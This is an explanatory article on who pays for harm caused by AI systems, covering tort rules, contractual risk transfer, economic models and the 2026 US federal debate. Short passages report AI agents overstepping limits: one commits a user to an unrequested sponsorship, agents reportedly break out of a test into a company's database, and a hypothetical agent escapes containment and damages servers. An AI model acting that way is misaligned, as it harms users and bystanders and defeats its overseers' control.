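# AI liability: reducing harm or passing on the cost

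## How liability for AI harm arises and how it is passed on

AI liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm that an artificial intelligence system causes. An AI system is not a legal person and has no money of its own, so the responsibility falls on the people and companies behind it. In the United States, several families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, alleging that conversations with a chatbot contributed to a suicide. By January 2026, Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

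A company that expects to pay claims for harm caused by its AI system can make the system less dangerous. It can also arrange for someone else to pay, which may leave the system just as dangerous. Whether a legal rule encourages companies to reduce the danger or pass on the cost depends a good deal on who builds and sells the system and on the contracts between those companies.

### The chain from developer to bystander

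For example, a *developer* trains a general-purpose AI model. A small software company, the *intermediary*, buys access to the model and uses it to build a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A pharmacy chain, the *deployer*, puts the chatbot on its website. A customer, the *user*, asks whether two drugs are safe to take together, and the chatbot wrongly says they are. The customer takes both, grows drowsy while driving and hits a cyclist, a bystander who has never used the chatbot or heard of the companies that made it.

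The developer has a contract with the intermediary, the intermediary has one with the pharmacy, and the pharmacy has terms of use with its customer. The pharmacy usually has no contract with the developer, and the cyclist has no contract with any of them. Some chains also include data suppliers and cloud companies. Others are shorter, because a developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the deployer. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expected the market for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to consist of many intermediaries buying from a handful of developers. A flaw in one model could then cause many products to fail at once.

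Knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. Users know best how they will use a system, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, but they may know nothing about weaknesses that others found earlier in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, for each company's limited view beyond its own contractual partners. The pharmacy can question the intermediary but will rarely have a right to see the developer's safety tests.

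### When the law makes somebody pay

The cyclist has to rely on tort law, which lets an injured person claim damages without having a contract with the injurer. In the 19th century, according to an article on products liability in the legal publication Lawfare, American courts generally let people injured by a product sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. The decision in *MacPherson v. Buick*, early in the 20th century, removed that restriction. Today a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. According to another Lawfare article, this duty does not come from contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it.

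*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty, fell short of the required standard and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. Weil and colleagues suggest that reasonable care by the developer of a powerful model might include making the model refuse illicit requests, searching for ways around those refusals before release, and guarding the model against theft. The cyclist would need to identify a similar precaution that one of the three companies failed to take and that would have prevented the crash.

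Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. But outside narrow circumstances, it gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Nobody was physically injured, so negligence law would probably give him little help against the developer.

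Under English law, too, the developer may not be liable for some harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harm. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Negligence claims would then more often fall on the intermediary and the deployer.

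Under *strict liability* the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning unusual ones that carry a high risk even when people take reasonable care. Some scholars want to include advanced AI among them. The taskforce describes a case with a similar result in English law. A hospital could be liable to a patient for a fault in an AI diagnostic tool it bought, even if it had taken every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The hospital would then have to seek a contribution from the company that made the tool.

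*Product liability* makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. It is only partly strict, though people often describe it that way. US law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Liability for a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from its intended design, is close to strict, but such defects are rare in software because the copies are the same. For design defects, the test in most states is whether a feasible alternative would have been substantially safer without a comparable sacrifice in price or performance. This is similar to the test for negligence, except that the claimant can focus on the product and need not prove that anyone was careless.

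A prior question is whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan finds that no US state court has clearly settled this for software, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers of defective components liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. If the medicines assistant were on sale in Europe, the cyclist might have a claim against both the intermediary and the developer, and could collect the whole award from either one (joint and several liability).

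Proof remains difficult under all of these rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harm is hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. In California, under a recent statute, AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

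### Ways of passing on the cost

Tort law determines who must pay the injured person, but companies have several ways to influence who ultimately bears the cost.

Contract terms are one way to pass on liability. A *disclaimer* is a clause in which one party refuses responsibility for certain losses. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that sellers still offer software "as is", although courts long ago threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes how a model developer might exclude liability for whatever a customer does with the model and leave testing to the deployer. A *liability cap* limits how much one party can recover from the other, often to a sum linked to the fees. An *indemnity* is a promise to pay another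 party's losses or legal claims. In an example from Forrest and Gressel's *Indemnification Issues in the AI Space*, a company licenses out an AI tool and agrees to pay the customer if the tool causes a specific kind of harm. A customer can also indemnify the supplier.

A company can also pass on the cost without the agreement of anyone else in the chain. It can buy insurance, and it may already have some cover without having thought about AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that several existing types of liability policy cover AI losses "silently". The company can also put a risky product into a separate company. The law normally treats a company's debts as its own and not its owners', so a subsidiary with few assets can leave claimants with a judgment it cannot pay. Lawyers call such a defendant *judgment-proof*.

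Finally, a liable company can raise its prices. Tsoy (2026) models a developer that sells access to competing businesses in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In this model, a developer that the law makes liable can recover part of the cost through higher access fees. Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that including injury cover in the price is reasonable for some physical harm, provided that the risk is insurable, the company can prevent the harm most cheaply and consumers have little incentive to avoid it themselves.

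A contract between two companies does not normally bind an injured outsider. Suppose the medicines assistant gives the same bad answer to many people, and a court orders the pharmacy to pay the victims $20 million. The pharmacy pays, then claims under an indemnity from the intermediary. The intermediary claims against the developer, but their contract caps the developer's liability at $100,000. If the intermediary has only $3 million of its own, the pharmacy recovers $3.1 million and bears the other $16.9 million. The victims still receive everything the court awarded, as long as the pharmacy can pay.

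The cap would not have protected the developer if the cyclist had sued it directly and won, because the cyclist never agreed to the cap. Under the European directive, no contract term can limit or exclude liability towards a person injured by a defective product. A user who clicked through terms of use is in a weaker position under other laws, because a court may enforce some of the limits in those terms.

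The intermediary in this example is in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". Its customer wants protection and its supplier will not give any, so the intermediary bears the losses it cannot pass on. Here those losses exceeded its assets, so most of them fell back on the pharmacy.

### Risk transfer and risk reduction

*Risk transfer* moves the cost of a possible harm to someone else, while *risk reduction* makes the harm less likely or less severe. Security managers have used this distinction for years. *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists transfer and mitigation as separate responses to risk and cautions that transfer lowers neither the likelihood of a harmful event nor its consequences.

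That is true of the transfer itself. But whoever takes on the risk also takes on the incentive to reduce it, and may or may not act on that incentive.

Suppose that the medicines chatbot has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. The expected loss is 0.01 × $20 million, or $200,000 a year. For $40,000 a year, the developer can train the model further on drug interactions, which halves the probability to 0.5% and the expected loss to $100,000. The extra training is worth doing because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year for $40,000. Assume for now that the victims always sue and win.

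If the developer is liable and can pay, it buys the fix. It spends $40,000 and saves $100,000 in expected damages.

Now suppose the pharmacy is liable instead and can pay in full. It cannot retrain the model, but it can pay the developer to do so, directly or through the intermediary. Any price between $40,000 and $100,000 leaves both better off, so the developer still retrains the model even though the pharmacy now bears the risk.

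In the last case, the liable deployer is a start-up with $1 million and no insurance. It can lose at most $1 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year. The fix would halve that to $5,000 but cost $40,000, so the start-up will not pay for it. The developer is not liable, so it has no reason to pay either. The victims' expected harm stays at $200,000 a year, of which they can expect to recover at most $10,000.

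| Who is liable | Expected payment without the fix | Expected payment with the fix | Saving from the fix | Does anyone buy it for $40,000? | Expected harm to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, able to pay | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes | $100,000 |
| Deployer, able to pay | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes, if it can judge the fix and contract for it | $100,000 |
| Deployer with $1 million | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | No | $200,000 |

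On these figures, a deployer needs at least $8 million at stake before the fix pays for itself. If victims recovered their losses through lawsuits in only a third of cases, even a wealthy developer would save only about $33,000 and would not make the fix.

When the deployer is solvent, the result depends on a bargain with the developer that may fail. The pharmacy has to know the problem exists, believe further training will halve it, and have some way of checking that the developer did the work. The accountability horizon makes each of these harder. Other customers of the same model would also benefit from the fix, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

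A developer may also invest too little in safety if it negotiates its fees afterwards, because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. Tsoy finds this in a model that covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. In a simplified version with the numbers above, if the developer has already spent the $40,000 when talks begin and can obtain only 30% of the pharmacy's $100,000 saving, it gets back $30,000. A developer that foresees this loss will not do the training.

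A developer that raises its fees to cover expected damages still saves $100,000 by making the fix, so passing on the cost this way need not weaken its incentive. If it instead buys full insurance at a premium that stays the same whatever it does, the saving goes to the insurer and the developer loses its financial reason to make the fix. Economists call this weaker incentive *moral hazard*. A premium that fell by more than $40,000 after the fix would restore the incentive.

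A transfer can also improve safety. Suppose that retraining does not work, and that the only effective precaution is for a pharmacist to review risky answers before customers see them, which again costs $40,000 a year and halves the risk. The developer cannot do this. If the developer starts out liable and the pharmacy agrees to indemnify it, the risk moves to the company that employs the pharmacists. A solvent pharmacy will then pay for the reviews, but one with only $1 million will not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the economics of accident law the principle that liability should rest with the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. Often several parties can reduce the harm, the developer by retraining and the pharmacy by reviewing. A rule or contract that frees one of them from all liability then encourages that party to do too little.

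## The case that liability makes developers take more care

A developer that makes its medicines chatbot safer pays for the work itself, but much of the benefit goes to people like the cyclist, who are not its customers. Supporters of liability start from this mismatch. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) writes that developers and their customers capture most of the gains from more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on third parties who had no choice. Economists call a cost that falls on third parties an externality. Damages make the developer pay that cost, which gives it a reason to take the precautions it would take if its own property and staff were at risk.

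Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is one of the main advocates of this view. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says the key advantage of liability over regulation is that the government doesn't need to know which steps would make a system safe. The company, which has most of the expertise, has to work that out. A blog post from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, adds that liability can work even when people disagree widely about how large the risks are.

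### How much care a liable developer takes

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard model of this incentive in 1980. A firm spends an amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *L*. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes chooses *x* to minimise

*x + p(x)L*

which is the cost of care plus the expected damages. The firm keeps spending until one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm, or in symbols until *−p′(x)L = 1*. The same sum is also the total cost to everyone, counting the firm and its victims together, so the amount of care that is cheapest for the firm is also the best amount for society.

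The medicines chatbot had a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm, and $40,000 of extra training halved that chance. Suppose the developer can buy more rounds of training at the same price, and each one halves the remaining risk.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $40,000 | 0.5% | $100,000 | $140,000 |
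| $80,000 | 0.25% | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| $120,000 | 0.125% | $25,000 | $145,000 |

Under strict liability, the developer pays the total in the last column, so it buys two rounds. A third would cost $40,000 and save it only $25,000.

Negligence produces the same result if the court knows all these figures. The court then sets the standard of reasonable care at two rounds. A developer that buys only one is negligent and faces a total cost of $140,000, while one that buys two owes no damages and pays only the $80,000. The developer therefore buys two. Under strict liability the developer bears the remaining $50,000 of expected harm, whereas under negligence the victims bear it.

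In practice, courts cannot see everything a developer does. Suppose the first round leaves a clear record and the second consists of checks that no outsider could reconstruct afterwards. A claimant cannot prove that the second round was missing, so under negligence the developer skips it and the expected harm stays at $100,000. Under strict liability the developer buys it, because it pays for accidents whether or not anyone can identify the missing precaution. This matters a good deal for AI because much of the relevant care happens inside the company. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, Weil expects claimants to find it extremely difficult to name a reasonable step that would have prevented their injury.

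The two rules also differ in how they affect the amount of risky activity. Suppose the chatbot earns $100,000 a year before any spending on safety. Under negligence, the developer spends $80,000 on care, keeps $20,000 and launches the product, although the victims lose $50,000 a year on average. Under strict liability, the developer also pays for those losses, so its costs come to $130,000 and it does not launch. Negligence law rarely addresses the decision to launch because, as Weil notes in the same summary, courts do not count holding back an AI system among the reasonable precautions a developer should have taken. Weil would like a developer that is unsure about a system to consider waiting six months for better tools to inspect it, and strict liability gives it a financial reason to do so.

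One objection to strict liability is that lawsuits are an expensive way to insure people, as Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, has long argued in work on product liability. A health insurer pays a patient's bills without asking who caused the injury, while a liability insurer also has to pay for lawyers and experts, and companies pass the premiums on in their prices. Suppose the remaining $50,000 of expected harm costs $55,000 to insure through the victims' own policies and $75,000 through the developer's. If courts can see perfectly how much care the developer takes, strict liability adds $20,000 a year to the cost of the chatbot without making it any safer. Even if courts can't see the second round of training, which costs $40,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm, strict liability gains only $10,000 by encouraging it, less than the extra $20,000 for insurance.

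The objection is persuasive for moderate harm to paying customers, many of whom already have health insurance. It is weaker for bystanders, who get nothing in return for the risk. It also becomes weaker as the hidden precautions prevent more harm. If the hidden round of training prevented $500,000 of expected harm, the extra insurance cost would hardly matter. Weil's proposal concerns risks many times larger than that.

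### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

Shavell's model assumes that the firm can pay *L* in full. Some AI disasters would bankrupt any company, and a few would leave no working courts to sue in. A developer that expects to pay no more than it owns will therefore take too little care over the largest risks.

Weil proposes that courts or legislatures treat training and deploying AI systems that are hard to predict and control as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability. Weil would also let juries award *punitive damages*, on top of the victim's compensation, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have gone much worse. The developer would in effect pay in advance for the larger disaster, through smaller cases in which someone can still collect damages.

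Let *U* be the expected harm from outcomes too large to compensate, and let *q* be the chance that the system causes a smaller, related harm that leads to a lawsuit. If the court adds *U/q* to the award in that lawsuit, the developer's expected punitive damages are *q × U/q*, which equals *U*.

Weil gives AXRP the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, or 100 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that US regulators use, *U* is $1 billion. If the chance of a smaller incident is 1 in 10, the punitive award should be $10 billion, which Weil understands is about the most that insurance policies currently cover. The example also includes a one in a million chance of human extinction, which adds about 8,000 expected deaths. This raises *U* to $81 billion and the award to $810 billion, more than almost any company could pay. The proposal therefore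 extends liability a long way, but the punitive award can become too large to collect.

*U* and *q* are not enough to set the award, because a developer might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, it could train a model to avoid embarrassing failures in public but leave whatever made the model dangerous in place. Weil accepts that this is a real problem, so he would make punitive damages depend heavily on an elasticity, the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes cost-effective steps to cut the smaller risk by 1%.

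Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and damages another company's servers. Better containment might cut the chance of such incidents by 10% and the chance of a catastrophic escape by 8%, an elasticity of 0.8. Teaching the medicines chatbot about drug interactions would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so its elasticity is close to zero. The agent's escape would lead to large punitive damages, while the chatbot accident would lead to little more than ordinary compensation.

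Weil expects each side to call experts to estimate these numbers and the jury to choose between them, much as juries already put a figure on pain and suffering. He thinks the awards can be quite inaccurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, because a developer responds to the average award it expects. This is reasonable for a company facing many claims, but there may be very few cases of this kind, and a jury that has just heard about an accident may overestimate how likely a worse one was. The need for these estimates also weakens LawAI's point about disagreement. People can compensate a victim after an accident without agreeing on how likely it was, but a jury needs a probability to set damages for a disaster that never occurred.

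The legal obstacles are considerable. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil finds no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. With a statute, developers would also know the rule before the first accident, whereas courts can only decide cases as they arrive.

Cristian Trout, who writes on insurance for AI risks, argues that such awards may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, an objection that legislation would not remove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the smaller accident caused $20 million of harm, Weil's $10 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) leaves some room for argument, because the court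 upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly on account of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But that potential harm was to the party that sued, while Weil's formula counts potential harm to millions of strangers. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the case. Trout's objection looks strong under present law. If courts held punitive damages to nine times the compensation, the award would be $180 million, less than 2% of what the formula requires.

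In *The limits of liability*, Weil acknowledges that the mechanism also fails for disasters that are unlikely to produce smaller warnings first. If the chance of a related smaller incident is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the award needed to cover the same $1 billion of expected harm rises from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Executives who think that warning incidents are rare, or who underrate the danger altogether, will also not change their plans because of damages they never expect to pay. Weil would therefore require insurance as well, so that a more cautious insurer has to approve the risk.

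Liability also gives developers too little reason to fund safety research that their competitors can use. A new method for detecting deception in models, for example, can help every developer and is hard to keep secret. If it cost $10 million to develop and saved each of five developers $4 million in expected damages, it would be worth $20 million in total, but no single developer would pay for it. Liability raises the method's value to each company without giving any of them a share of the others' savings. Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies instead. He also excludes election interference and other diffuse harms that rarely give rise to a claim. He doubts that damages would much influence government officials or foreign developers with few assets in the country where the injury occurs.

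### The federal debate in 2026

In 2026 the argument moved from law reviews into US federal politics. In March the White House was still wary of liability. According to The Fulcrum's summary of its policy framework, the White House asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability rules and not to hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. A draft Senate bill from Marsha Blackburn that month would instead expose developers to claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

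By September Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, was presenting liability as the main safeguard. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he refused to give AI companies a "liability shield" after a safety researcher at Anthropic publicly put the risk of human extinction at up to 10%. OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him telling Congress the same month that nothing would do more for safety than making AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate".

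In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. Weil relies on the same incentive but supports liability only if the law changes, because negligence claims are hard to prove and ordinary damages do not cover the largest risks.

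Several members of Congress agree with Weil that new law is needed. At the end of September, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, had made a similar argument in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. They said the bill relies on the prospect of liability to encourage safety steps and does not prescribe particular ones.

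The newer bills differ on whether care should be a defence. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard close to negligence. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also calls for strict liability, but only for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or that significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The institute argues that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The incentive would be real for a disaster costing a few billion dollars, but it would stop growing once damages exceeded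 what the developer could pay. Weil's proposal for punitive damages in smaller cases is meant to address this limit.

Anthropic wants liability to operate alongside regulation. Its June *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed federal testing and reporting duties, but said that complying with them should not by itself confer immunity or a safe harbour, and that claims under state common law should survive. When a draft bill based on the framework leaked in October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said it preserved the role of state common law on liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In November its chief executive outlined further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed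 limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. All five would constrain developers before any harm occurs, and Bessent and Sacks prefer to avoid new rules of that kind.

It is unclear how far existing law would make a developer pay. Eastland found few precedents on who is responsible for damage caused by a rogue agent, or on how careful its developer has to be. The developer and the user both shape what a model does, and courts have not settled how to divide responsibility between them. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

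This uncertainty reduces care in Shavell's model. If the developer of the medicines chatbot thinks a court is only 50% likely to hold it liable, each round of training saves it half as much in expected damages. The first round now saves $50,000, which is still more than its $40,000 cost. The second saves only $25,000, so the developer stops after one round, and the victims' expected harm is $100,000 a year instead of $50,000.

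## The case that contracts put risk where it is best managed

Companies that cannot predict how a court would divide responsibility can divide it themselves by contract. A developer and a pharmacy, for example, can agree in advance who will pay if a chatbot gives a wrong answer, and adjust the price accordingly. People who prefer contract to tort law expect such agreements to put the risk on the company that can manage it at the lowest cost, because both sides gain from that arrangement. If they are right, it matters much less whom the law makes liable in the first place.

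### Straying cattle and the cheapest precaution

The argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer costs $3 in lost crops.

If the cattle-raiser is liable, he must pay the farmer that extra $3 to keep the third steer, so he keeps it only if it earns him more. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and keeping the steer still costs him $3 because he gives up that money. The herd is the same size under both rules, and only the neighbours' wealth differs. The same reasoning applies to the medicines chatbot, which the developer retrained whether the developer or a solvent pharmacy was liable.

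Coase first assumed that bargaining costs nothing, an assumption he called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. They will only do this if the gain is larger than the cost. Retraining the chatbot produced a net gain of $60,000, so $70,000 in legal fees and audits would have prevented the deal. The legal rule would then have decided whether anyone made the fix.

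Coase thought the costs of bargaining would be especially high when an activity harms many people, as factory smoke does, and that government regulation might then work better. He also pointed out that a single firm can replace contracts with internal decisions. A developer that runs its own chatbot has no deployer to bargain with, although its users and bystanders are still outside the firm.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a rule for accidents where bargaining is too expensive. As Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in an encyclopedia entry, the rule applies when either side could have prevented the accident alone. It tells the court to place the loss on whoever could have done so most cheaply, the *cheapest cost avoider*, who may be the injurer, the victim or a third party. The parties would have reached the same result themselves if bargaining were free.

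The rule works less well when the companies don't know each other's costs and so can't tell which of them a court would hold liable. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that both then take too little care, because each company's precautions also protect the other from liability. A contract can avoid this problem by naming the responsible company in advance. But the cheapest-avoider idea does not always favor contracts. For physical injuries, Logue uses it to argue that manufacturers and deployers should pay regardless of fault, partly because cognitive biases make consumers hard to deter.

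### Dean Ball's proposal and the replies

Dean Ball made the case for contracts in AI in two Hyperdimensional essays from February 2025. He expects judges to extend tort law to AI even if legislatures do nothing, so he thinks defending the status quo is the riskiest course for developers. He considers two compromises, in which developers would gain protection from lawsuits by accepting a central regulator or following industry standards, and then sketches a more unusual system built on contracts.

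In this system, AI agents representing the developer and the customer would negotiate a contract for each commercial use. The terms would depend on the risk, so a developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover but offer a hospital much less. The contract could also provide for payments to injured third parties. In return, the law would shield developers from tort claims. Legislators could set minimum terms. Developers would have to publish basic information about training, security and test results so that customers could judge what they were buying.

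Automated negotiation would reduce the bargaining costs that worried Coase, and a florist could get tailored terms without hiring a lawyer. Ball says the system probably would not cover catastrophes. He doubts liability does much about them either, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. He suggests that collective insurance, like the federally supported scheme for nuclear power, may be a long-term answer.

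A commenter on the essay replied that the main dispute is about people who have no contract with the developer. Contracts are voluntary, and the terms a bystander would accept depend on what the law would award without one. Leaving the loss with the bystander is also a policy choice, and an inefficient one when the developer could have prevented the harm more easily. The commenter agreed that litigation is expensive but said the expense hurts injured people too, and would rather reduce it than take away their claims.

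Ball answered that contracts can help with some harm to third parties, and that safety advocates focus on such harm and give too little attention to the risks that ordinary businesses face today. Another commenter was willing to let contract law handle harm to users, but asked who should pay when a user misuses a system, injures someone else and has no money.

The objection about bystanders is a serious problem for the tort shield. A developer and a florist could set aside money for injured cyclists, but neither would gain from it. If legislators required it, they would be deciding what victims receive, which liability law already does.

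### One developer and many customers

Even when nobody outside the contract gets hurt, bargaining may not produce the right amount of safety. Tsoy examines this with one developer and several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect for training.
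2. Each business bargains separately with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each business decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The businesses compete by choosing how much to sell.

In the basic version, only the businesses pay for accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. The cost to a business of each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

*a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

*n* is the developer's safety data and *k* is the business's own. The term *a* covers production and the accidents that data can't prevent, while *b* sets the size of the accident costs that data can reduce. The exponent *β* measures how quickly those costs fall as data increases. *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the developer's data is less relevant to each business than the business's own. If *ρ* is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the developer's data points are worth 100 of the business's own. If *β* is also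 0.5, a business has to quadruple its total to halve its avoidable accident costs.

Each business has a target for total safety data and collects whatever the developer has not supplied. The developer's data therefore saves every business money, and the developer recovers part of that saving through its fees.

Suppose there are 100 businesses, every data point costs $1 and *ρ* is 0.5. The businesses still collect some data themselves, and the developer gets half of what they save.

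| Developer's data points | Saving per business | Total saving | Cost to developer | Net gain to all companies | Developer's half, less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | $25 | $2,500 | $625 | $1,875 | $625 |
| 2,500 | $50 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 |

All the companies together do best with 2,500 points, but the developer does best with 625. The businesses would gain as a group by paying for more, but each one bargains alone, so no agreement covers the benefit to all of them.

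In this example the final products are equally safe in both cases, because each business makes up the difference with its own data. The developer's low investment wastes money but does not cause more accidents. Low investment can reduce safety when the developer supplies so much data that the businesses add none. Even then the result is uncertain, because a business with lower accident costs can take sales from its rivals, and this competition leads it to value safety more than the industry as a whole does.

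Tsoy also finds that the developer invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges per token (a small unit of text that a model processes). A per-token fee raises the cost of each sale, so the customer loses more than the developer gains.

In an appendix, Tsoy considers the case where the developer is liable too. Dividing the existing liability differently changes only the access fee. Suppose a business expects $100 in accident costs and the law moves $40 to the developer. The developer raises its fee by $40, and both companies earn and invest the same as before. This is Coase's result again, with the access fee in place of the payment between neighbours.

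Additional liability is different because it has two opposing effects. The incentive to invest in safety is then proportional to

*(1 − a − a′ − w)(b + b′)*

where 1 is the highest price any consumer would pay and *w* is the cost of running the model. The developer's new liability consists of *a′*, for accidents that data cannot prevent, and *b′*, for those it can. The second bracket grows, since preventing an accident now saves more money. The first bracket shrinks because the business is less profitable, which leaves less to spend on safety.

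Suppose the first bracket is 0.50 and *b* is 0.010, so their product is 0.0050. New liability with *b′* = 0.005 and *a′* = 0.05 raises the product by 35%, to 0.45 × 0.015 = 0.00675. If *a′* is 0.20 instead, the product falls by 10%, to 0.30 × 0.015 = 0.0045. So a law encourages investment if it mainly charges for preventable accidents, but can discourage it if most of the charges are for unpreventable ones. Even in the second case, the law may reduce harm because the companies sell less.

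Tsoy also considers *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. These give customers an alternative, which lowers the developer's fees but does not change how much the developer invests while the customers stay. If customers switch, each has to build up safety data alone, and the total amount of data is generally lower because no developer is investing for all of them.

These results are theoretical, and Tsoy does not estimate the quantities from real companies' data. Tsoy also assumes that the customers are alike and that AI does not let one of them drive the others out of business.

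### Using AI to shift the blame

In Tsoy's model, customers adopt AI because it lowers their costs. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) considers another motive: someone else may have to pay when things go wrong.

The paper's model includes one developer and one professional, such as an architect deciding whether to use a risky design. An AI system recommends for or against it. When the system's information is sound, the recommendation is correct. Otherwise the system hallucinates (gives a confident answer with no sound basis) and is right only half the time. The architect can pay to check the recommendation, but a check may miss a hallucination. Both sides are indifferent to risk and can pay any damages in full. The architect cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, and their contract cannot include payments that depend on whether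 harm occurs.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with numbers that can be read as thousands of dollars. The risky design earns the architect $4,000. It has a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case it causes $20,000 of harm to other people and $4,000 of damage to the architect's reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

Suppose the system's information is sound half the time and it recommends the design, so the chance of a flaw is 12.5%. If the architect is liable, going ahead without a check is worth $1,000 to the architect on average and checking first is worth about $1,870, so the architect checks. If the developer is liable, going ahead without a check is worth $3,500 to the architect and checking first about $2,370, so the architect skips the check and other people bear more risk.

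Developer liability can also keep an AI system off the market. Suppose the system's information is sound only 20% of the time. An architect who is liable would still use it, with checks, for an average gain of about $200 per design. If the developer is liable instead, the architect would pay up to about $1,970 for the system but would never check it. The developer would spend about $310 on making it more accurate and still expect to pay about $1,780 in damages. Those costs total about $2,090, which is more than the architect would pay, so the developer does not sell the system.

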